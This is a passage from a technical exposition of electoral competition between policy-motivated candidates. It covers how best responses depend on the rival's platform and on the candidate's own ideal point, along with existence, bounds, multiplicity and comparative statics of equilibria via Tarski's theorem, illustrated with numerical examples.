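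Since this electorate is symmetric, R's best platform doesn't always follow L's either. If L moves right from 0 to 0.25, R's best platform moves left, from about 0.816 to 0.75.

Quadratic loss almost repairs the failure. The table shows L's best response for three combinations of loss and density, with t_L = 0 throughout.

| R's platform | Quadratic loss, uniform density | Linear loss, triangular density | Quadratic loss, triangular density |
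|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 0.3000 |
| 0.75 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.3429 |
| 0.90 | 0.3000 | 0.2141 | 0.3539 |
| 0.98 | 0.3267 | 0.1901 | 0.3556 |
| 1.00 | 0.3333 | 0.1835 | 0.3554 |

In the last column the response rises until R is at about 0.98 and then dips very slightly. The slope condition fails with R at 1, where L's loss is 2.81 times as steep at R's platform as at L's own and the condition requires a ratio of at least 2.91. The dip is too small to matter in practice, and it would not arise if R's ideal point were 0.9, because R would never stand further right than that. But it shows that quadratic loss and a log-concave electorate do not together guarantee strict single crossing.

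### When the candidates are nearly sure where the median voter is

The dip is much larger when the candidates are less uncertain about the median voter's position. One example keeps the quadratic loss and t_L = 0, but has that position normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1.

| R's platform | L's best response | L's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 50% |
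| 0.8 | 0.39 | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 94% |

L's best platform moves in the same direction as R's while L is less likely to win than R. Once L is well ahead, if R becomes more extreme, L can move back towards its own ideal point and still win more often. With R at 1, L's loss is about 3.3 times as steep at R's platform as at L's own, which is below the ratio of about 12 that the condition requires.

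When the median is known, L can win from positions closer to its own ideal point as R moves away, which gives L an incentive to move towards that point. Much of this incentive remains if the median is normally distributed with a small standard deviation. A uniform distribution removes it, because a step towards R raises L's chance of winning by the same amount wherever the midpoint between the candidates is.

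## When a candidate's best platform follows their own ideal point

L's ideal point affects L's gain from winning but not its chance of winning, because voters compare only the two platforms. A more extreme L has a reason to concede less, because it dislikes concessions more, but also a reason to concede more, because R's victory would be worse for it. The direction of L's response is therefore not obvious.

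The baseline example shows how the two reasons compare. R is at 1, and L's best response is 1/3 when its ideal point is 0. Suppose L's ideal point moves to 0.1. With both platforms unchanged, L's gain from winning falls by 15 per cent, from 0.889 to 0.756, so L has less reason to concede. But the steepness of L's loss at its own platform falls by 30 per cent, from 0.667 to 0.467, so a further concession harms L less. The second fall is proportionally larger, so L's best response moves right.

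*Does Ideological Polarization Lead to Policy Polarization?* (Denter, 2025) models two parties that have fixed ideological positions and choose platforms on a separate policy issue. Suppose the parties know the voter's ideology and are unsure only how the voter will rate them on qualities unrelated to policy. Putting more weight on ideology then means each party loses more if it is defeated, but it doesn't make concessions on the policy issue more painful. Only the fear of defeat grows, so both parties moderate. A change in a candidate's ideal point, by contrast, affects both how much the candidate loses from defeat and how much they lose by conceding, so we need a condition that compares the two.

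### The condition

Write u(x, t) for the payoff from policy x of a candidate whose ideal point is t, and G(x, t) = u(x, t) − u(y, t) for the gain from winning when the rival is at y. Rodríguez and Zambrano assume strict log-supermodularity of the gain from winning. For L, take two ideal points t < t' and two platforms x < x', with t' ≤ x and x' < y. The assumption is

G(x', t') / G(x, t') > G(x', t) / G(x, t).

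Each side of the inequality is the fraction of the gain from winning that L keeps after moving from x to the more moderate x'. Under the assumption, L keeps a larger fraction if its ideal point is further right. For R, the same inequality applies to platforms between L's platform and R's ideal point. Moving right increases R's gain from winning, and the proportional increase is assumed to be larger if R's ideal point is further right.

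In the baseline example with R at 1, suppose L moves from 0.2 to 0.4.

| | Ideal point 0 | Ideal point 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| L's chance of winning | +16.7% | +16.7% |
| L's gain from winning | −12.5% | −6.25% |
| Product | +2.1% | +9.4% |

The top row is the same in both columns, and it would be the same for any other electorate too.

### Why the best response does not fall

Suppose L's ideal point moves right from t to t', while R's platform stays fixed at y, to the right of t. Rodríguez and Zambrano prove that if x is any best response of L at t, and x' is any best response at t', then x' is at least as large as x.

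- Suppose first that t' is at or to the right of x. L's best response always lies between its ideal point and R's platform, including the ideal point itself. Both of these are now at or to the right of x, so x' is too.
- Suppose instead that t' is to the left of x, and that x' is smaller than x. Then t < t' ≤ x' < x < y, which is the order in which the assumption applies.
- Since x is a best response at t, moving from x' to x multiplies L's chance of winning by enough to make up for the smaller gain. The product of the two ratios is at least 1.
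- At t', the ratio of the chances is unchanged and the ratio of the gains is strictly higher. The product is therefore greater than 1, so x is strictly better than x' at t'. This contradicts x' being a best response.

The same argument shows that R's best response does not fall when t_R rises, as long as L's platform is to the left of the new t_R.

The proof requires only that F always gives each candidate some chance of winning. It doesn't need log-concavity, a single-peaked payoff or the single-crossing assumption about the rival's platform. A candidate's best platform can therefore move in the same direction as their ideal point but in the opposite direction to the rival's platform. In the previous section's last example, with a normally distributed median voter, L moves left from 0.40 to 0.30 as R moves right from 0.6 to 1. But if R stays at 1 and L's ideal point moves from 0 to 0.1,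 L moves right from 0.30 to about 0.32.

This result takes R's platform as fixed. In equilibrium R responds too, so the full effect of a change in an ideal point also depends on how each candidate responds to the other.

### Quadratic loss

With quadratic loss, L's gain from winning factorises:

(y − t)² − (x − t)² = (y − x)(x + y − 2t).

The fraction of the gain that L keeps when it moves from x to x' is therefore

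[(y − x') / (y − x)] · [1 + (x' − x) / (x + y − 2t)].

Only the last denominator depends on t. It is positive because both platforms are to the right of t, and it shrinks as t rises, so the fraction strictly increases, as the assumption requires.

When the median voter's position is uniformly distributed, the previous section's formula for L's best response gives the size of the move. These are the values with R at 1.

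| L's ideal point | L's best response | L's concession |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.369 | 0.269 |
| 0.2 | 0.411 | 0.211 |
| 0.3 | 0.459 | 0.159 |

L's platform at first moves about a third as far as L's ideal point, and this proportion rises towards 1 as the ideal point approaches R's platform. Because the platform moves less than the ideal point, a more extreme L concedes more but still ends up with a more extreme platform.

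### Risk aversion

For other loss functions, it helps to write the payoff as a function w of the distance between the policy and the ideal point. Suppose w is smooth and decreasing, and let a = x − t and b = y − t be L's distances from its own platform and from R's. A small concession reduces L's gain from winning at the proportional rate

w′(a) / [w(b) − w(a)].

The numerator and denominator are both negative, so the rate is positive. When t moves right, a and b shrink by the same amount. Log-supermodularity requires the rate to fall when this happens, or equivalently to rise when both distances grow. Taking the logarithm of the rate and differentiating gives the condition

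w″(a) / w′(a) > [w′(b) − w′(a)] / [w(b) − w(a)].

Bernhardt and colleagues call w″/w′ a voter's absolute risk aversion. It measures how quickly the payoff steepens relative to how steep it already is. The left side of the condition is L's risk aversion at its own platform. The right side is an average of L's risk aversion over the distances between a and b, with more weight where the payoff is steeper, because w′(b) − w′(a) is the integral of w″ from a to b, w(b) − w(a) is the integral of w′, and w″ is w′ multiplied by risk aversion.

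If risk aversion falls with distance, it is higher at a than anywhere else in the range, so its value at a exceeds the average. The condition then holds for every pair of platforms, and adding up small moves gives strict log-supermodularity. Conversely, if risk aversion rises over some range of distances, the condition fails for any two platforms whose distances from L lie in that range.

| Loss at distance d | Risk aversion | As distance grows |
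|---|---|---|
| d^α, with α > 1 | (α − 1)/d | falls |
| d | 0 | constant |
| e^(kd) − 1, with k > 0 | k | constant |
| e^(d²) − 1 | 1/d + 2d | falls until d is about 0.71, then rises |

Every power loss with an exponent above 1 therefore satisfies the assumption. The formula (α − 1)/d is undefined at distance zero, but the proportional rate still rises with distance because the marginal loss is zero at distance zero and positive at every other distance.

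Rodríguez and Zambrano give quadratic loss and the exponential payoff −e^(x−t) + x as examples of payoffs that satisfy their assumption. In the exponential payoff, the added x makes L's risk aversion 1/(1 − e^(−d)), which falls with distance, whereas it would otherwise be constant.

Risk aversion matters because L faces a gamble between its own platform and R's. A concession works like insurance. L accepts a slightly worse policy if it wins in return for a smaller chance of getting R's policy. When L's ideal point moves left, its distance from both policies grows by the same amount. If L is less risk-averse at greater distances, it takes less insurance and chooses a platform further from R's than it would have with its original ideal point.

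Economists usually assume the reverse about money, that people mind a risk of a given size less as they become better off. A candidate who likewise minded risk less when policies were closer to their ideal point would break the pattern. But no candidate with a smooth payoff can be like this at every distance. The payoff is flat at the ideal point, so w′ approaches zero there, and w″/w′ must become very large somewhere close by. At greater distances, smoothness and concavity don't determine whether the candidate minds risk more or less as policies get closer.

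### The same condition at symmetric platforms

Bernhardt and colleagues place the parties' ideal points at −ψ and ψ and look for an equilibrium with platforms at −x and x. Each party is then at distance a = ψ − x from its own platform and b = ψ + x from its rival's. In terms of these distances, their assumption A2 is that, whenever x lies between 0 and ψ,

w″(a) / [w′(b) − w′(a)] > w′(a) / [w(b) − w(a)].

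Multiplying both sides of A2 by the positive factor [w′(b) − w′(a)] / w′(a) gives the risk-aversion condition above. This condition is the local form of log-supermodularity, for small changes in a platform and an ideal point, and it applies only where the platforms are symmetric. For a given ψ, it covers only pairs of distances that add up to 2ψ, but it covers every pair if it holds for every ψ.

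Bernhardt and colleagues use A2 to show that symmetric equilibrium platforms move apart as the parties' ideal points do. They call the assumption "reasonably weak" and prove that it holds if w is a strictly increasing and strictly concave transformation of w′. This condition is equivalent to risk aversion falling with distance, because the slope of the transformation is w′/w″. They prove the result for power losses separately, although power losses also meet this condition.

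Their parties may also value holding office for its own sake. This makes the condition easier to satisfy when w is strictly concave, because the reward for office is a part of the gain from winning that doesn't shrink when a party becomes more moderate.

### When the ideal point cancels out

If L's loss is proportional to distance, its gain from winning is (y − t) − (x − t) = y − x, and t disappears. With exponential loss, the gain is

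e^(k(y − t)) − e^(k(x − t)) = e^(−kt)(e^(ky) − e^(kx)).

Here t only scales the whole expression by a constant, so it does not affect which platform is best. In both cases the fraction of the gain that L keeps after a concession is the same for every ideal point, and the strict inequality becomes an equality.

L's ideal point still limits its platform, because L never moves to the left of it. In the previous section's example with linear loss and a median voter uniform between 0.2 and 0.8, L's best response to a rival to the right of 0.2 is 0.2 whether its ideal point is 0 or 0.1. If its ideal point is 0.3 and the rival is further right, L stays at 0.3. Once L's ideal point passes 0.2, its platform moves one for one with its ideal point until it reaches R's platform.

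Roemer works out the equilibrium for linear loss. In our notation, L maximises F(m)(y − x) and R maximises [1 − F(m)](y − x). If neither candidate is at their ideal point, the two first-order conditions are

f(m)(y − x)/2 = F(m) and f(m)(y − x)/2 = 1 − F(m).

The left sides are equal, so F(m) must be 1/2. The midpoint is therefore the median of F, and the distance between the platforms is 1/f, where f is the density at that median. This gives

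x = median − 1/(2f) and y = median + 1/(2f).

Roemer's formula looks different because the uncertainty in his model is an error of up to β, in either direction, in forecasting the vote share. His platforms lie on either side of the median, at a distance of β divided by the density of voters. The chance of winning in his model has a density f equal to the density of voters divided by 2β, so the two formulas agree. If voters are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and β is 0.2, f is 2.5 and the parties stand at 0.3 and 0.7.

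The parties choose the same positions whether their ideal points are 0.2 and 0.8 or 0 and 1. Roemer calls this "peculiar (indeed, Downsian)", because the parties care only about policy, yet their exact preferences make no difference. This feature disappears in his tax example, where the loss is quadratic. With the same β of 0.2, parties whose favourite tax rates are 0.55 and 0.45 propose 0.54 and 0.46. If their favourite rates are 0.65 and 0.35, they propose about 0.59 and 0.41.

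With exponential loss, the same steps place the platforms ln(1 + k/f)/(2k) on either side of the median. If the median voter is uniform between 0.2 and 0.8 and k is 5, the candidates stand at about 0.36 and 0.64, compared with 0.2 and 0.8 under linear loss. Risk aversion brings the candidates closer together. But because it is the same at every distance, their ideal points still have no effect unless a candidate's platform is already at their own ideal point.

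### A reversal

Under the last loss function in the table, e^(d²) − 1, a policy at distance 2 is about 31 times as bad as one at distance 1. Suppose L is at distance 1 from its own platform and distance 2 from R's. L's risk aversion is 3 at its own platform, but its weighted average between the platforms is about 4.1, so the inequality is reversed. In the setting of Bernhardt and colleagues, ideal points of −1.5 and 1.5 and platforms of −0.5 and 0.5 give these distances, so A2 fails there.

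For example, suppose the median voter's position is uniformly distributed between −3 and 3, and R stands at 2. If L stands at x < 2, L's chance of winning is (x + 8)/12.

| L's ideal point | L's best response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 |

As L's ideal point moves right from 0 to 0.5, L's best platform moves left. When the ideal point is 0, L would lose so much from R's victory that it moves far from its ideal point to prevent it. Moving the ideal point to 0.2 reduces L's gain from winning with a platform of 1 by 54 per cent, but reduces the steepness of L's loss at that platform by only 44 per cent. L therefore has less reason to move all the way to 1. In the baseline example, the gain from winning falls by a smaller percentage than the steepness does.

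The reversal needs large distances as well as an unusual loss function. At distances of 1/3 and 1, as in the baseline example, the same loss function gives a risk aversion of about 3.7 at L's platform and an average of about 2.9, so L moves in the usual direction. For the same reason, L's best response in the table rises again once its ideal point is well past 0.5.

Comparing just two ideal points, as Amir and Rietzke do, may also not reveal the reversal. If L's ideal point moves from 0.2 to 0.8, L's best platform moves right, from 0.95 to 0.97, even though it would move left at first if the ideal point changed gradually.

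## Existence, number and iterative bounds of equilibria

The last two sections covered how one candidate responds to a fixed rival platform. When both candidates respond to each other, monotone best responses guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

Equilibrium platforms lie between the two ideal points, so we can look for them in the square of pairs (x, y) with both x and y between t_L and t_R. The joint response to a pair in this square replaces x with L's best response to y, and y with R's best response to x, using the largest best response if a candidate has several. The joint response is also in the square, because a best response is always between the candidate's ideal point and the rival's platform. If best responses are monotone, the joint response preserves order, meaning that moving both platforms right never moves either response left. A pair that equals its own joint response is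 an equilibrium.

### Tarski's theorem

Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that every order-preserving map from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point that the map leaves unchanged. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The square of platform pairs is a complete lattice if one pair ranks above another when both its platforms are at least as far right.

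Suppose platforms lie on a line, and let φ(x) be L's best response to R's best response to x. If both responses are monotone, φ never falls. Its graph starts at or above the diagonal φ(x) = x, because φ cannot be lower than t_L, and ends at or below it, because φ cannot be higher than t_R. Since φ cannot jump down, its graph must meet the diagonal, and L's platform there is part of an equilibrium.

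Tarski's proof takes a few lines.

- Collect every x for which φ(x) ≥ x. The collection contains at least t_L. Let z be the lowest number that is at or above everything in it.
- For any x in the collection, x ≤ φ(x) ≤ φ(z), because φ never falls. So φ(z) is also at or above everything in the collection, which means that φ(z) ≥ z.
- Applying φ to both sides gives φ(φ(z)) ≥ φ(z). So φ(z) is itself in the collection, and φ(z) ≤ z.
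- Therefore φ(z) = z.

Every fixed point belongs to the collection, so z is the largest fixed point. The same argument with the inequalities reversed gives the smallest. The proof does not require continuity, and it works the same way for pairs of platforms.

Rodríguez and Zambrano apply the theorem to the joint response. Using each candidate's largest best response gives the largest equilibrium, in which both platforms are at least as far right as in any other equilibrium. This holds even when the other equilibrium involves a smaller best response, because switching to the largest one never moves a platform left. Using the smallest best responses gives the smallest equilibrium, in which both platforms are furthest left.

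The smallest equilibrium is the one in which L is most extreme and R is most moderate, not the one with the smallest gap between the platforms. Under strict single crossing, the equilibria in between can be ranked the same way. If R stands further right in one equilibrium than in another, L cannot stand further left, so the candidates are never both more moderate in one equilibrium than in another.

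### The older route to existence

Earlier existence proofs relied on convexity instead of order. Roemer remarks in a footnote that the proofs Wittman published in 1983 and 1990 are incorrect, and refers readers to his own article, *Political-economic equilibrium when parties represent constituents* (1997), for a discussion. That article also contains existence theorems for elections on a line.

Roemer's proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which allows a candidate to have a set of best responses but requires the set to have no gaps. If 0.2 and 0.4 are both best responses, every position between them must be too. A payoff with a single hump guarantees this. As an earlier section showed, the payoffs in Roemer's tax example dip at some tax rates, so he cannot assume a single hump everywhere.

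Roemer therefore considers only "decent" responses, his term for policies that a party prefers to its rival's and that have some chance of winning. He shows that they form an interval. If a party has no decent response, it may be indifferent between copying its rival and various policies that are sure to lose, with gaps between them. In that case, Roemer keeps only the copy. After these two adjustments, an equilibrium exists if each party's payoff has a single hump over its decent responses. The log-concave chances of winning and concave payoffs discussed earlier are enough for this.

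Roemer thought the question of existence was still open. In his model the chance of winning comes from the distribution of voters and the parties' forecasting error, and he knew of no simple condition on these that would guarantee an equilibrium. Existence is easier to guarantee in the game here, which starts from the distribution F of the median voter. An equilibrium exists if F and 1 − F are log-concave and payoffs are concave.

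Each route covers cases that the other does not. Roemer's allows best responses to fall. In the earlier example with linear loss and a triangular density, strict single crossing fails, but an equilibrium still exists at platforms 0.25 and 0.75. Tarski's theorem allows payoffs with several humps and best responses that jump, as long as the jumps are upward. It also ranks the equilibria, whereas Kakutani's theorem shows only that at least one exists.

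For two candidates on a line, another theorem of Tarski's connects the two approaches. It shows that a function from an interval to itself has a fixed point if it never jumps down, even if it decreases in places. Roemer's assumptions rule out all jumps in φ when best responses are unique, and monotone responses rule out downward jumps because φ never decreases.

Both proofs also depend on having a single issue. Duggan and Fey study policy-motivated candidates who compete on several issues and know how people will vote. With three or more issues, the kind of equilibrium one would expect between candidates with opposed interests almost never exists, and adding a little uncertainty about voting does not restore it. Their main model omits rewards for office, partly because these add a jump to the payoffs that could itself have caused the failure. They attribute the failure to a lack of the convexity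 that Kakutani's theorem requires. Tarski's theorem cannot easily replace Kakutani's, because with several issues there may be no ordering of platforms that both candidates' responses preserve.

### Closing in from the ends

Monotone responses also let us calculate where equilibria can be. L's best response is furthest left when R is furthest left and furthest right when R is furthest right, so if R's platform lies in some range, L's best responses to the two ends bound its best responses to everything in between. The same is true for R. We can start with the widest possible ranges, replace each candidate's range with the one between its best responses to the ends of the rival's range, and repeat.

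In the baseline example, L's best response is y/3 and R's is (2 + x)/3. At the start, we know only that both platforms lie between 0 and 1.

| Round | Range for x | Range for y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1/3 | 2/3 to 1 |
| 2 | 2/9 to 1/3 | 2/3 to 7/9 |
| 3 | 2/9 to 7/27 | 20/27 to 7/9 |
| 4 | 20/81 to 7/27 | 20/27 to 61/81 |

Each round makes both ranges a third as wide. The ranges shrink to the single point x = 1/4, y = 3/4, which solves x = y/3 and y = (2 + x)/3, so this is the only equilibrium. The midpoint is 1/2, and each candidate wins half the time.

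When there are several equilibria, the ranges do not shrink to a single point. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, showed for a large class of games that the lower ends converge to the smallest equilibrium and the upper ends to the largest. In the baseline example, the upper ends start at (1, 1) and move to (1/3, 1), (1/3, 7/9) and (7/27, 7/9). They never increase, and they stay at or above every equilibrium. Since payoffs are continuous, the limit of a sequence of best responses is itself a best response, so the upper ends converge to an equilibrium, which must be the largest.

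Without continuity, the iteration can converge to a point that is not a fixed point. Let φ(x) be halfway between x and 1/2 when x is above 1/2, and x/2 otherwise. This function never decreases, and its only fixed point is 0. But if we start at 1, the sequence 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, ... converges to 1/2, which φ sends to 1/4, so we have to start again from 1/2. Cousot and Cousot (1979), in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*, handle such cases with transfinite sequences, which continue past a limit. In the election game an ordinary sequence is enough, because payoffs are continuous.

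Candidates never share a platform in equilibrium, so neither the lowest corner of the square, where both stand at t_L, nor the highest, where both stand at t_R, is an equilibrium. This excludes the case Milgrom and Roberts warn about, in which the bounds are too wide to be useful because the highest and lowest conceivable choices are both equilibria. The first round therefore always rules out some positions. In particular, L never concedes more in equilibrium than it would against a rival at t_R.

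### Predictions that need less than equilibrium

In equilibrium each candidate correctly anticipates the other's platform, but the bounds hold under a weaker assumption. A platform is strongly dominated if some other platform is better for the candidate whatever the rival does. A rational candidate never chooses such a platform, and a rival who knows this can rule that platform out, which may make some of the rival's own platforms dominated. Milgrom and Roberts proved that, in their class of games, the smallest and largest strategies left after repeatedly eliminating strongly dominated ones are those of the smallest and largest equilibria.

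In the baseline example, the elimination follows the table. Wherever R stands, every platform to the right of 1/3 is worse for L than 1/3. In the same way, R never stands to the left of 2/3. Once L knows this, every platform to the left of 2/9 is worse for it than 2/9. Only 1/4 and 3/4 survive every round. The candidates therefore reach the equilibrium if both are rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. They do not need to guess that their rival will play it. The result also rules out equilibria in which candidates choose their platforms at random.

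Milgrom and Roberts assume that the payoffs, or some increasing transformation of them, have increasing differences for every pair of choices. Rodríguez and Zambrano's single-crossing assumption compares only platforms with L to the left of R. That is enough to bound the equilibria, which always have the platforms in this order. Eliminating dominated platforms also requires comparing payoffs when L is to the right of R. These extra cases change nothing in the baseline example, but with other beliefs about the median voter one would have to check them.

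The same bounds apply to candidates who learn from experience. Milgrom and Roberts show that if candidates contest a series of elections, and each eventually chooses only platforms that make sense given the rival's recent behaviour, their platforms end up within the bounds. This condition covers candidates who respond to the rival's last platform and those who respond to the average of the rival's past platforms. If the baseline candidates begin at their ideal points and respond to each other's last platform, they move to 1/3 and 2/3, then to 2/9 and 7/9, then to 7/27 and 20/27. They alternate between being more moderate and more extreme than in equilibrium, but their distance from it shrinks by two thirds each time.

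### When there is only one equilibrium

There is only one equilibrium if the product of the slopes of the two candidates' responses stays below 1. Suppose there were two equilibria, with R's platforms a distance b apart. If L's response has a slope of at most p, L's platforms are at most pb apart. If R's response has a slope of at most q, R's platforms are then at most pqb apart, which is less than b if pq is less than 1, a contradiction. In the baseline example the product is 1/9, and two successive rounds shrink each range to 1/9 of its previous length.

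Milgrom and Roberts use a stricter test for price competition between firms, which for two players requires each slope to be below 1. The election game passes this test if it meets two conditions from earlier sections: F and 1 − F are log-concave, and the gain from winning is strictly log-supermodular. For smooth loss functions, the second condition means that risk aversion falls with distance.

Suppose R moves right by a distance d and L's ideal point also moves right by d. If the voters moved by d too, L would face the same problem shifted right by d, and would move by exactly d. Because the voters stay where they are, the midpoint is now further right in the same electorate, and log-concavity of F implies that a concession there raises L's chance of winning by a smaller percentage. So L moves by at most d. By the previous section's result, returning L's ideal point to its original position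 moves L's platform weakly left, and strictly left if the loss function is smooth. Overall, L moves right by less than d.

The same argument applies to R. So if best responses are monotone, there cannot be two equilibria, because each candidate's two platforms would have to be closer together than the other's. Log-concavity discourages candidates from following each other, as found in an earlier section, and so helps to prevent multiple equilibria.

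### An election with three equilibria

Risk aversion that rises with distance can produce several equilibria. Suppose the loss function is e^(d²) − 1, as in the previous section, but d is now the distance between the policy and the ideal point. The ideal points are −1.5 and 1.5, and the median voter's position is uniformly distributed between −5 and 5. Best responses are monotone because the density is flat and payoffs are strictly concave.

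| Equilibrium | L's platform | R's platform | L's chance of winning | L's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −1.43 | −0.65 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Middle | −0.51 | 0.51 | 50% | 28 |
| Largest | 0.65 | 1.43 | 60% | about 2,200 |

In the smallest equilibrium, L stays near its ideal point and R makes nearly all the concessions. L has little to fear from losing, because R's position is also close to L's ideal point. R will concede a great deal to avoid defeat, since L's position is far from what R wants. In the largest equilibrium the roles are reversed.

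The middle equilibrium is the only symmetric one. Vives and Vravosinos explain that in a game with strategic complementarities and interchangeable players, the smallest and largest equilibria are symmetric, so if there is only one symmetric equilibrium, it is the only equilibrium. Candidates with opposed ideal points are mirror images of each other and not interchangeable, so this argument doesn't apply to them. Reflecting the line turns the smallest equilibrium into the largest. A proof that there is only one symmetric equilibrium, like the one by Bernhardt and colleagues, therefore doesn't rule out asymmetric ones by itself.

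The candidates also disagree about which equilibrium is best, and not just in this example. If payoffs are strictly concave, L prefers whichever of two equilibria has R further left. In the equilibrium further to the right, R could have chosen its more moderate platform from the other equilibrium but preferred a riskier one. Since R is risk-averse, the riskier platform must shift the average policy to the right. L dislikes both the shift and the risk, so L would gain if R alone moved back to the moderate platform. L would then do at least as well by switching to its own platform from the other equilibrium, which is a best response to R's moderate platform. Milgrom and Roberts describe similar conflicts in games where some players gain and others lose when their rivals choose higher strategies.

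With several equilibria, the model predicts a range for each platform. In the example, the bounds place L between −1.43 and 0.65 and R between −0.65 and 1.43. Both ranges include the centre, so they do not show which side of it either candidate will be on. The equilibria are more informative because they link the two platforms. If L is at −1.43, R should be at −0.65.

Learning narrows the choice of equilibrium because the middle one is unstable. Each response has a slope of about 1.3 there, so the product of the slopes is about 1.7 and small deviations grow. If both candidates start slightly to the left of it and keep responding to each other, they end up at the smallest equilibrium, and if they start slightly to the right, they end up at the largest. An observer who sees both platforms move right cannot be sure that anyone's preferences have changed, because the candidates may have moved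 from one equilibrium to another.

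## How a shift in one ideal point moves both platforms and the expected policy

When L's ideal point moves right, L's best response to any given platform of R's also moves right. If best responses are monotone, R then moves right as well. L now faces a more extreme rival and moves right again. If the product of the response slopes is below 1, these moves get smaller each time and the platforms converge to a new equilibrium.

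In the baseline example, the candidates stand at 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose L's ideal point moves from 0 to 0.1 and the candidates take turns responding.

| Step | L's platform | R's platform |
|---|---|---|
| Old equilibrium | 0.2500 | 0.7500 |
| L responds to its new ideal point | 0.2869 | 0.7500 |
| R responds | 0.2869 | 0.7623 |
| L responds again | 0.2909 | 0.7623 |
| R responds again | 0.2909 | 0.7636 |
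| New equilibrium | 0.2914 | 0.7638 |

A more moderate L makes R more extreme, but R moves only a third as far as L, so the gap between the platforms shrinks from 0.5 to 0.472. The midpoint moves right, and L's chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.528. The expected policy, which is the average of the two platforms weighted by each candidate's chance of winning, rises from 0.500 to 0.515.

### The multiplier

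Let a be the rate at which L's best response rises with t_L when R stays put, and let s_L and s_R be the slopes of the two candidates' responses to each other. For a small change dt in L's ideal point, the platforms change by

dx = a·dt + s_L·dy and dy = s_R·dx.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

dx = a·dt / (1 − s_L·s_R).

L's total move is its first move, a·dt, times the multiplier 1/(1 − s_L·s_R). This multiplier is the sum of the series 1 + s_L·s_R + (s_L·s_R)² + ..., whose terms are L's successive moves in the table as multiples of the first. In the baseline example both slopes are 1/3, so each of L's moves is about a ninth of the one before and the multiplier is 9/8. Multiplying L's first move of 0.0369 by 9/8 gives 0.0415. The actual total is 0.0414, because L's slope drops slightly below 1/3 once its ideal point is positive.

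L's first move therefore accounts for most of the change. This is always true with uniform beliefs and quadratic loss. Neither slope exceeds 1/3 when the ideal points lie between 0 and 1, so the multiplier never exceeds 9/8. Both the first move and the multiplier are smaller when the candidates know more about the voters. If the median voter's position is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the same change in L's ideal point moves L's platform by only about 0.006 and R's by about 0.001.

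Under the related LeChatelier–Samuelson principle, a person reacts less to a shock at first than they eventually do, once they can also adjust other choices. Alexandrov and Bedre-Defolie (2017), in *LeChatelier–Samuelson principle in games and pass-through of shocks*, extend this principle to games, where the later adjustments include those of other players. They show that it holds in supermodular games whose equilibria move monotonically with the shock, and give sufficient conditions for games in which some or all responses fall.

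With two candidates, the signs of the best-response slopes determine which way each platform moves. The table assumes that the product of the slopes is between −1 and 1 and that L first moves to the right.

| L's slope | R's slope | Multiplier | R's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Above 1 | Right |
| Any | Zero | 1 | None |
| Zero | Positive | 1 | Right |
| Positive | Negative | Below 1 | Left |
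| Negative | Positive | Below 1 | Right |
| Negative | Negative | Above 1 | Left |

The principle fails when the slopes have opposite signs. For example, if R's slope is negative and L's is positive, R moves left in response to L's first move, and L then moves partway back. In the earlier example with linear loss and the median voter's position uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.8, both slopes are zero, so R stays at 0.8 when L's platform moves.

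### Changes of any size

The multiplier describes small changes near a single equilibrium. Theorem 1 of Rodríguez and Zambrano covers changes of any size and does not require derivatives. It assumes strict single crossing, which makes each candidate's response rise with the rival's platform, and strict log-supermodularity of the gain from winning, which makes the response rise with the candidate's own ideal point. If t_L rises but stays to the left of t_R, L's platform does not fall in either the smallest or the largest equilibrium. The same is true of R's platform when t_R rises.

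The theorem covers only how a shift in a candidate's ideal point affects that candidate's own platform, but the fixed-point argument shows that both platforms move. Here is that argument for the smallest equilibrium when t_L rises.

- Let (x', y') be the smallest equilibrium after the rise.
- With L's old ideal point, L's smallest best response to y' is no further right than x'. R's smallest best response to x' is still y'.
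- The old joint response therefore takes (x', y') to a pair that is no further right in either platform.
- Tarski's argument shows that the smallest equilibrium of the old game is at or to the left of every pair with this property. So neither of its platforms is to the right of its counterpart in (x', y').

The argument for the largest equilibrium starts from the old largest equilibrium and applies the new joint response, which moves neither platform left. L's old platform may be to the left of its new ideal point. In that case, if R's old platform is to the right of L's new ideal point, the argument can start with L at that ideal point instead. If R's old platform is not to the right of it, the result follows immediately, because both platforms in any new equilibrium are at or to the right of L's new ideal point.

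Monotone best responses to the rival do not by themselves guarantee that a candidate's platform moves in the same direction as the candidate's ideal point. The previous section's election with three equilibria has monotone best responses, but its loss function, e^(d²) − 1, violates log-supermodularity. When L's ideal point moves right from −1.5 to −1.4, L's platform in the largest equilibrium moves left from about 0.65 to about 0.62.

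### Equilibria in between

No equally general result holds for equilibria between the smallest and the largest. Rodríguez and Zambrano draw a case in which such an equilibrium exists before the ideal points rise but has no counterpart afterwards. This cannot happen if F and 1 − F are log-concave, because there is then only one equilibrium under Theorem 1's assumptions.

An equilibrium in between can also survive and move the wrong way. Recall that φ(x) is L's best response to R's best response to x, and that equilibria are the points where φ(x) = x. Suppose there is an equilibrium with L at 0.4, and that φ has a slope of 1.5 there, so that φ(x) = 0.4 + 1.5(x − 0.4) nearby. A rise in t_L adds 0.01 to φ. The new equilibrium solves

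x = 0.41 + 1.5(x − 0.4),

which gives x = 0.38. L's response to every rival has moved right, and yet L's equilibrium platform has moved left by 0.02. The multiplier gives the same answer: the product of the slopes is 1.5, so the multiplier is 1/(1 − 1.5) = −2.

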